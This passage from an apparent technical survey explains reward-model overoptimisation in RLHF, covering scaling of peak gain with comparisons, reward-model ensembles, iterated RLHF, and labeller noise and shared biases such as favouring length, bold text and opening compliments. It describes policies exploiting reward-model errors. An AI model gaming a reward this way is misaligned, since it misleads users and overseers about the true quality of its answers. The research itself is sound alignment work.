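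The law implies that the theoretical upper limit rises very slowly as comparisons are added. Suppose every response is relevant, so p = 1, and the KL budget is not the constraint. With 3,000 comparisons, the limit is σ√(2 log 6,001), or about 4.2σ. With 300,000, it is σ√(2 log 600,001), or about 5.2σ, so a hundred times as many labels raises it by 24%. The percentage increase is larger if the comparisons overlap less with what the policy will face. When only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the same increase in labels raises the limit from 2.9σ to 4.2σ, or by 45%.

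The law also indicates that the KL budget should grow in line with log M. Stopping much earlier leaves part of the attainable gain unused, while going much further risks overoptimisation without raising the limit. The law is less useful for choosing a particular budget. For 3,000 comparisons and p = 1, the construction stops benefiting from a larger budget at about 4.4, while the upper limit stops rising at about 8.7. In best-of-N, these budgets correspond to about 210 and about 16,000 samples.

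### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

The theory assumes that responses are unrelated, so learning that one clear, correct answer is good gives no information about another clear, correct answer. Real reward models generalise from the responses they were trained on to similar ones, so the theory's law may not hold for them.

Aouad and colleagues therefore repeated the gold-model experiment with newer networks. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 Arena prompts. The team trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. To test them, the team generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold score that each reward model reached.

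With noiseless labels, peak gain was close to linear in √log M for all three reward model sizes (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). For the smallest model, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. The results held when the team replaced best-of-N with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that weights the 8,192 samples as an optimal policy would.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It provides much weaker evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm, which had an R² of 0.990 for the smallest model. When a third of the labels differed from the gold model's order, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest model slightly better. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. Even another hundredfold increase, to 30 million comparisons, would add 59% of the gain seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons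 under the square root of the logarithm, and 74% under the plain logarithm.

Two features of the design limit what a developer can infer. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the amount of data. They also found each peak using gold scores on the test prompts, whereas a developer has no gold model and must look for the peak with new human judgements.

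Nobody has yet tested the law with human labels, full policy training, or comparisons chosen adaptively as the reward model improves. Human labels could make a large difference, because a gold model leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The proof doesn't cover adaptive collection, because it assumes that the pairs were chosen in advance.

Full training will probably gain less reward than the idealised version. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest reward gain that any method can achieve at a given KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-N came close to this limit, while the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short. When scores are normally distributed, as in Aouad and colleagues' model, the limit grows with the square root of the KL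 divergence.

By the same analysis, a weak KL penalty is risky because it amplifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores a response one point too high, the optimal policy's odds of producing it rather than an accurately scored response rise by a factor of e^(1/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. That factor is about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the resulting loss of true quality can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

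Ordinary accuracy is still useful. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study a reward model that usually orders pairs of typical responses correctly. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves an optimal win rate against the starting policy. If N is too large, overoptimisation still occurs. They also give a variant that penalises responses the starting policy was unlikely to write, and prove that its performance does not decline as N grows.

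### Averaging several reward models

If different reward models overrate different responses, a developer can train several and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of doing this with groups of five models. The first takes the average score and the second takes the lowest. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, so that disagreement between the models lowers the score. The table shows the scores each method gives two invented responses, with the variance multiplied by 0.5 in the third.

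| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

One faulty reward model is enough to make A win on the average, but B wins under the other two rules.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and trained their reward models on 46,000 comparisons, either with correct labels or with a quarter of them reversed. In best-of-N with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 samples, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

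In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final quality. Four or five reward models in the ensemble seemed to be enough.

The members of these ensembles shared a pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately, since the members' errors had less in common. This takes much more compute than training five reward models from one base. They also found that taking the lowest score worked worse than their other rules for combining scores, including the plain average, so it may not work as well with human comparisons as it did for Coste and colleagues.

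Combining scores also causes a problem because they have no fixed zero. One reward model may score every response to a prompt 3 points higher than another does, so the lowest score always comes from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the chosen and rejected scores towards zero.

No rule for combining scores from an ensemble of reward models removes an error that every member makes. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, all members of an ensemble gave high scores to some long replies that did not answer the question. Policies trained against ensembles still wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was general quality and too short when the goal was factual accuracy. Chat policies overused stock answer formats.

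Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error matters. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. This is the same correction as for comparisons from one conversation. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble is worth 1.7 independent models, and no number of extra members can bring it to more than 2.

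In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. Four independent models would have halved the typical error, but these cut it by about 18%. The four may be somewhat more independent than this suggests, because the test measured their errors against another learned reward model, and any noise in that model's scores looks like an error that all four share. Language models acting as judges also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

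Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. If every member overrates a response by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if the response were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can distinguish these cases by analysing the scores alone, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a program that checks the answer.

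Using an ensemble brought a modest benefit in their own test. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Selecting answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of them, about 3 points more than single models did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. An ensemble also requires running several networks on every response.

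### Comparing the new policy's responses

Collecting new comparisons on the new policy's responses adds human judgements where the reward model most needs them. Labellers can then reject responses that the old reward model overrated.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

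R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of a single long run adds βd log k to the gain. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. The α term doesn't change, so on this account new comparisons counteract the errors that grow with distance but not the ordinary noise in the scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences, as long as each new policy restarted from the original policy. Most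 of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. This gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which matters a great deal when one round supplies only about 1,000 comparisons. But the extra data does not explain the whole improvement, because reward models trained only on the latest round also supported much more optimisation than the first, with no more data.

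The starting point for each new policy also mattered. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice, though it discards the progress of earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, damage from early overoptimisation persisted even with better reward models in later rounds. Starting partway between the original and latest policies allowed a steady recovery on average, but not in the runs that had overoptimised most.

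Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from successive rounds instead of pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, it performed almost as well as pooling by the fourth round, but it required scoring every response with every accumulated model.

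## Random disagreement between labellers

People can judge the same pair differently on different occasions, whereas a gold model always returns the same preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset of chat ratings, in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. These cases show that some of the noise in preference data comes from labellers being inconsistent with themselves, but not how often this happens, because the researchers searched for large gaps.

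### How often labellers agree

Developers usually measure noise by giving the same pair to two people and recording how often they pick the same response. Chance is 50%.

| Data | People compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2020), training data | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Summaries, one subset | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Summaries, same subset | Researchers with each other | 73% |
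| InstructGPT (2022) | Labellers who made the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who made none of it | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's chat data (2022) | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |

The labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' project seem to have agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with one another, but the standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues screened their training labellers but not the second group, yet the second group agreed more. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for how well they wrote to the model and did not check their agreement with anyone, which may help to explain its lower agreement rate.

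Labellers also disagree more on harder pairs. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two varied samples from the same policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a model's summary with a human one. After discussing the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from details that one of them had missed, although people also give way in discussions.

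Reported agreement is much higher in newer datasets, but the figures are not comparable with earlier ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with specialists for science, code and languages other than English. Cohen's kappa is 0.89, but, as with its 2024 comparisons, NVIDIA kept only the three judgements that agreed most on each pair and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart.

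This kind of selection raises agreement even when the labels are random. If five people each flip a coin to choose between A and B, at least three will always match, so keeping the best-matching three gives perfect agreement on every pair. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's six-step scale, and the specialists may well be better labellers, but we can't tell from the 0.89 how much better they are. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness ratings when collection began and 0.706 after extensive quality checks. The team and its contractor eventually excluded about half of the annotations.

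### Mistakes or toss-ups

An agreement rate of 72% doesn't mean that each labeller is right 72% of the time. Suppose one response in each pair is truly better, every labeller picks it with probability q, and their errors are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 0.72 gives an accuracy of q = 0.83, so the label error rate, ε, is about 17%. Accuracy is higher than the agreement rate because two labellers disagree when only one of them is wrong.

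The same 72% could arise even if no labeller made a mistake. Suppose labellers all agree on 44% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 56%. Two labellers would then agree on 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 72% of the pairs. The summarisation data contains pairs of both kinds. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries on which 22 votes split 11 to 11, and another on which all 22 went to the same summary.

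Majority voting helps to tell the two explanations apart. With independent errors, the majority of three labellers is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.92

If three labellers are each right 83% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 92% of the time. An equally accurate researcher should agree with that majority about 78% of the time, because 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78. If labellers disagree only on pairs where neither response is better, the majority's choice on those pairs is still random, and agreement stays at 72%. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label from three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, so most of the disagreement behaved like independent errors.

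The result exactly fits a mixture in which 19% of pairs are toss-ups and labellers are right 87% of the time on the rest. Two labellers would then agree 72% of the time, and a three-person majority would agree with a researcher 77% of the time. The estimate of 19% is fragile, since it would rise to 31% if the majority agreed with the researcher 76% of the time and fall to 3% if they agreed 78% of the time. Voting also can't distinguish mistakes from minority tastes. If one labeller in six prefers very short summaries, the other five will usually outvote that person, just as they would outvote a careless labeller.

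### Why a reward model can beat the agreement rate

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two labellers agree, because both labellers' choices are noisy, while the model can pick the more popular response every time. If 80% of labellers prefer A to B, two random labellers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a model that always picks A matches a random labeller 80% of the time.

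The highest held-out accuracy a reward model can reach depends on why labellers disagree. If each labeller independently made errors on 17% of comparisons, a perfect model would reach 83%. If all the disagreement came from pairs where neither response is better, it would reach only 72%, the same as a person. With the mixture above, it would reach about 80%.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained each reward model on data from four of them. The models predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. If errors are independent, a model with this accuracy picks the truly better response about 83% of the time, as often as a labeller does, and can still improve. Accuracy on the group left out was 69.6%. The gap suggests that the models had learned some preferences specific to the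 labellers they were trained on, so not all of the disagreement was random.

In an Anthropic experiment on about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from crowdworkers' labels. A model can be more reliable than the individual labels it learned from because random errors partly cancel during training.

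### What a random error costs

The cancelling requires extra data. To see how much, write each label as +1 if the labeller picked the first response and −1 if the second. If the first response is better, correct labels are all +1, but labels with an error rate of ε average only (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. The signal therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The random scatter in an average of n labels shrinks only with √n, so restoring the original ratio of signal to scatter takes about

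1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many labels. When errors are independent, (1 − 2ε)² equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so a developer can estimate the cost from the agreement rate alone.

| Agreement rate | Implied error rate | Labels that equal one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 25% | 3.8 |
| 72% | 17% | 2.3 |
| 77% | 13% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 5% | 1.3 |

At 72% agreement, 10,000 labels are worth about 4,400 clean ones. That loss is only 1.2 doublings of the data, which lowers accuracy by about 1.3 points at the rate measured on summaries. It has even less effect on the limit on optimisation, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

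The rule is approximate because it assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label and that the network averages over similar pairs. A network that memorises individual labels will also memorise the wrong ones, so more data may not help it as much.

### One label each, or three

A developer with a fixed budget can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. Taking a majority vote of three labels per pair lowers the error rate from 17% to 7.5%, which makes each voted label worth 0.72 of a clean one. But each vote uses three labels, so it takes 4.2 labels to match a clean one, compared with 2.3 when each pair is labelled once. A budget of 10,000 labels is therefore equivalent to 4,400 clean comparisons with one label per pair and 2,400 with three.

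Under this rule, single labels are more effective than repeated labels at every error rate. They are three times as effective when labels are perfect, since repeats then add nothing, and a third more effective when labels are barely better than chance.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion more carefully. It proves an upper limit on the errors of a classifier trained by its method. For a fixed budget, this limit is lowest with one label per example when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. An agreement rate of 72% implies that workers are right 83% of the time, just above that threshold. In the paper's image experiments, however, single labels were still best with much less accurate workers.

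Their argument assumes that new examples cost nothing. This is nearly true for chat, where a policy can write two more responses for a fraction of a cent. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more pairs. The assumption is less true in a field such as tax law, where good prompts may be scarce. Repeated labels also have benefits that the simple rule leaves out. NVIDIA collected three to five judgements per pair, which let it find and remove disputed pairs and average the strength of preference.

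Test sets are different, because wrong labels there distort the measurement itself. If true accuracy is the share of pairs on which a reward model picks the better response, then

measured accuracy = ½ + (1 − 2ε) × (true accuracy − ½)

If 17% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 83% however many pairs the test contains, and a true improvement of 1.5 points is measured as 1.0. If each test pair is instead given the majority label from three labellers, the perfect model scores 92% and the same improvement is measured as about 1.3 points. Repeated labels are therefore worth buying when the developer wants to know how accurate a model is. More pairs with one label each are enough to find out which of two models is better, since random errors shrink the difference without reversing it.

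Stiennon and colleagues made a similar distinction between training and testing. Labellers marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the team worked out the level above which each labeller's choices should agree with a researcher's 80% of the time on average. They used only comparisons above that level to choose between reward models, but kept the less confident labels for training.

### Flipping labels on purpose

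Researchers can test the effect of random errors by adding more of them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons in four public datasets. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data and report that accuracy changed little until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. The table shows a reward model's accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, as a share of its best accuracy.

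| Dataset | Most affected model | Least affected model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| LMSYS (Arena votes) | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 84.9% | 94.4% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 78.9% | 92.7% |

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing is already right half the time. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would score 66.5% if it kept 95% of that accuracy, which preserves most of its advantage over guessing. If it kept only 79%, it would score about 55%, which is close to useless. The most affected HH-RLHF model was therefore not robust in practice.

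The accuracy losses on PKU-SafeRLHF roughly match the rule that flipping a fraction p of labels leaves (1 − 2p)² of the data's value. Flipping 30% leaves 16%, which is equivalent to halving the dataset about 2.6 times. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that each doubling of this dataset raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model, so the predicted loss is 6 to 12 points. The models lost between 6% and 15% of their best accuracy. At 40% flips, only 4% of the value remains, so it isn't surprising that accuracy drops sharply at around that level.

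Random flips preserve the order of the scores because they weaken preferences without reversing them. If labellers would prefer A with probability p, flipping a share ε of the labels changes this to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is still above one half whenever p was, as long as ε is below one half. But the new probability can't exceed 1 − ε. With 30% flips, the labels can support a margin of at most log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, however much better the chosen response is. In the experiments, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased.

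This shrinking of the scores matters little for best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning it acts like a stronger KL penalty, so the policy moves less unless the developer adjusts β. Less extreme scores can also be better calibrated. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 0.18 to 0.09, because the original model was overconfident.

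Real labelling mistakes are spread unevenly across pairs. Meta's Llama 2 helpfulness model was far less accurate on close pairs than on clear ones, and annotators also agreed with each other less on close pairs. The separate safety model matched 94% of labels on the clearest safety pairs. Since no model can predict a random error, at most about 6% of those labels can be random errors.

Errors that fall mostly on close pairs do less harm than the artificial flips, because confusing two nearly equal responses matters little. They also mean that the 17% figure averages over very different pairs. To judge whether the labels are good enough, a developer should measure agreement separately on clear and close pairs.

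### When dropping labels helps

Stiennon and colleagues tried several ways of removing the least reliable labels, which generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing labels from the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

If all labels count equally in training, adding a small batch of noisier ones helps as long as its value of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate, is more than half that of the existing data. If the existing labels have an error rate of 17%, their 1 − 2ε is 0.66, so the new batch needs a value above 0.33, which means an error rate below about 33%. A labeller who is right two times in three is therefore just about worth keeping. On the summarisation project, even the weakest labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on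 the hardest pairs. If the researchers were right 83% of the time, those labellers were right about 73% of the time, comfortably above the threshold.

Unlike random disagreement, labels that are wrong more often than right pull the scores in the wrong direction. This seems to be why Skywork gained so much from reversing the public labels that its filter had rejected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that not all the discarded pairs were wrong or useless, because the models that filtered them had biases.

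Filtering for agreement can remove useful pairs along with bad ones. Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the summarisation data. One set had the highest agreement between labellers, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

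The low-agreement set gave clearly the worst model, as expected if many of its pairs were toss-ups. But the balanced set gave a better model than the high-agreement set. Pairs on which everyone agrees are often easy, and a model learns little from them about harder choices. The best mix also depends partly on what the developer wants to measure. In a comparison with expert ratings of news summaries, the high-agreement model's scores matched the ratings for factual consistency much better than the balanced model's did (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.35), while the balanced model did better on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51).

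### Is 39% of HH-RLHF wrong?

Several attempts to estimate noise in public datasets give alarming numbers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report these shares of suspect labels:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
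| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People (Reddit votes) | 47.8% |

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF can't be a rate of random error. If 39% of the labels were random errors, it would take about 20 of them to match one clean label, and no reward model could exceed 61% accuracy on held-out comparisons. Anthropic's own reward model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from its first phase of collection, and Meta's Llama 2 models matched 72% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 75% of its harmlessness labels.

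The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels conflict with a model's predictions. No person checked the flagged labels for the estimate. Pan and colleagues also worked with single responses instead of pairs. They counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice its number of comparisons, apparently because each chosen response became a "good" example and each rejected one a "bad" example.

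Labelling the chosen response "good" and the rejected one "bad" creates conflicts even when every comparison is correct. Suppose the two responses to a prompt are independent draws from the same range of quality, and a perfect classifier classifies a response as good if it is better than the median. In a quarter of pairs both responses are good, so the rejected one's "bad" label conflicts with the classifier's output. In another quarter both are bad, so the chosen one's "good" label conflicts with it. Half of all pairs therefore contain one such conflict, and one response in four would look mislabelled.

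The share of suspect labels rises when paired responses are similar in quality, because both then fall on the same side of the median more often. With normally distributed quality and a correlation of 0.77 within pairs, it reaches 39% even if every comparison is correct. Cleanlab's rule flags labels less readily than this simple classifier, so the calculation doesn't reproduce its result. But the effect is plausible for HH-RLHF, where Shen, Sharma and Qin found many more pairs with similar text than in UltraFeedback. The three datasets with few suspect labels are also the ones where Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual responses, which suit a test of single responses much better.

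HH-RLHF seems to be noisier than most datasets. When Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped more of the labels, the predictions of reward models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards 0.5 faster than those of models trained on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which suggests that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 25% if the two groups were equally accurate. The reward model's held-out accuracy of 74% implies an error rate of at most 26%. The true rate is probably lower than either figure, since some of the disagreement must come from comparisons with no clear winner and the reward model was not perfect.

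Pan and colleagues also propose a training method that ignores the labels that conflict most with those of similar responses. They tested it on the three cleaner datasets after flipping some of the labels. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the method reduced the mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. A policy trained with the resulting safety rewards also improved slightly, from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. However, artificial flips are easier to find than real mistakes because many fall on clear cases. The method also relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, so it may discard labels that reflect unusual tastes as readily as mistaken ones.

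### Weighting labellers by their reliability

A developer can keep all the labels and give more weight to better labellers. Suppose one labeller who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are each right 60% of the time pick B. A majority vote would choose B. But the first labeller's choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, while the other two choices each give odds of 1.5 to 1 for B, or 2.25 to 1 together. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for A, so there is an 80% chance that A is better.

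It is hard to tell which labellers are reliable when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts with the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer. It then estimates each labeller's accuracy against those answers, reweights the votes by accuracy, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Accuracy can take the form of a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each label for each true answer. This can show, for example, that a labeller says "tie" too often.

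The original method fails when each item has only one label, because every labeller then agrees perfectly with the majority. Khetan and colleagues solve this by replacing the majority vote with a classifier's predictions. They train the classifier on all the labels, estimate each labeller's accuracy from how often the labeller agrees with it, and then retrain it with the labels weighted according to those estimates. Two rounds were enough in their experiments. The method needs many labels from each labeller and a classifier good enough to distinguish careful labellers from careless ones.

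The benefit of weighting labellers depends on how much they differ in accuracy. If half are right 90% of the time and half 75%, ideal weights make the data only about 5% more valuable than equal weights do. If half are perfect and half answer at random, ideal weights double its value. Khetan and colleagues simulated a group of the second kind. On real crowdsourced labels for objects in photographs, the gain was small. With nine labels per image, their method scored 0.451 on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.447 for the older method, 0.433 for majority voting and 0.512 for correct labels.

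*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the older method to preferences. It used MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and allowed three answers: A, B or a tie. The average annotator had a reliability of 0.65, where random answers would give 0.33. Some of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a low score does not always mean poor work.

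The weighting changed many of the labels and raised the share of ties from 12% with equal votes to 29%. The team left tied pairs out of training and reduced the weight of pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. They then trained policies directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With one common training method and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on Arena Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs on which annotators felt least confident gave 45.2%. With a Qwen model and the same training method, the win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%, although it rose on another benchmark.

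The method requires knowing who made each label, which many public datasets omit. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues had to treat each judgement's position in the record as if it identified a person, which makes those reliability scores hard to interpret. A developer collecting new comparisons can avoid the problem by storing an anonymous identifier with every label. Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10% to 20% of each labeller's work from a shared pool of pairs, which allowed direct comparisons between labellers without paying for repeat labels on every pair. Labellers who all make the same mistake will still look reliable, because agreement is only a proxy for accuracy.

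## Errors that labellers share

### When more labels make things worse

Random mistakes partly cancel as a developer collects more labels, but mistakes that most labellers make together do not. Suppose a prompt asks which planet is the hottest. One response answers confidently that it is Mercury, because Mercury is closest to the Sun. The other correctly names Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat. If each labeller has a 70% chance of choosing Mercury, a majority vote goes wrong more often as the number of votes grows:

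| Labels on the pair | Chance that the majority picks Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 101 | over 99.9% |

If labellers chose Venus 70% of the time, the same figures would give the chance of a correct majority. A majority vote is more likely than a single label to give the answer most labellers favour, whether or not that answer is correct.

A reward model trained on many such labels gives Mercury a lead of about log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points. More labels only reduce the standard error of this estimate, from about 0.22 with 100 labels to about 0.02 with 10,000.

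The usual checks, labeller agreement and held-out accuracy, don't reveal the error. Two labellers agree on this pair 58% of the time, whether the 70% majority favours Mercury or Venus. Held-out accuracy is higher for a reward model that repeats the error, because scoring Mercury above Venus matches 70% of the labels and the correct order matches only 30%. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the labels, such as an answer key.

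Optimisation can also greatly amplify a slight preference that labellers share. Suppose labellers choose responses that open with a compliment 55% of the time, other things being equal. The compliment then adds log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 points to a response's reward. Under the formula for the optimal policy, this multiplies the response's odds by e^(0.2/β), or about 55 when β is 0.05. A policy that opened 10% of its responses with a compliment before optimisation would do so in 86% of them afterwards.

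### Length and formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) that the chosen responses in about 50,000 votes from Arena averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a much smaller gap in the human preference data it analyses, with averages of 956 and 940 characters.

Longer responses may be better, so these averages don't show how much of the preference for them is a mistake. To isolate formatting, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of responses identical except for one feature, such as bold text. A judge indifferent to bold would choose the bold version half the time. GPT-4 chose it 89.5% of the time, and a reward model trained on 700,000 comparisons from public datasets chose it 95.5% of the time.

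The team also tested how many biased labels it takes to produce such a preference. They started from about 71,600 comparisons, removed those containing the format being tested, and added a few pairs in which the formatted version always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 comparisons, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of pairs with lists raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The effect was probably this large because nothing else in the data contradicted the added pairs, whereas a real dataset also contains comparisons in which the plainer response wins.

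Reward models can exaggerate labellers' tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the choices of people and reward models on altered responses to questions from Arena. Their choices differed by about 15% on structured formatting but by more than 50% on vague statements and jargon. Reward models favoured vagueness and jargon more than people did, so labellers' tastes don't explain the whole bias.

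Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can leave it biased against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. A reward model that judged correctness alone would prefer both correct versions to the wrong one equally often. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, favoured the shorter version and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

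*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar drawback in earlier work. Balancing the lengths in the data, or training a separate output to absorb the effect of length, made scores depend less on length, but both methods lowered overall accuracy. Some prompts need a long answer, and the methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer response.

Fein and colleagues instead corrected the finished reward model. They averaged the representations of wordy and concise correct answers, took the difference as a direction p with length 1, and removed that direction from each representation h:

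h′ = h − (p · h)p

This correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. The method worked poorly on reward models' preference for agreeing with the user, which seems to depend too much on context to lie along one direction.

### Agreement with the user

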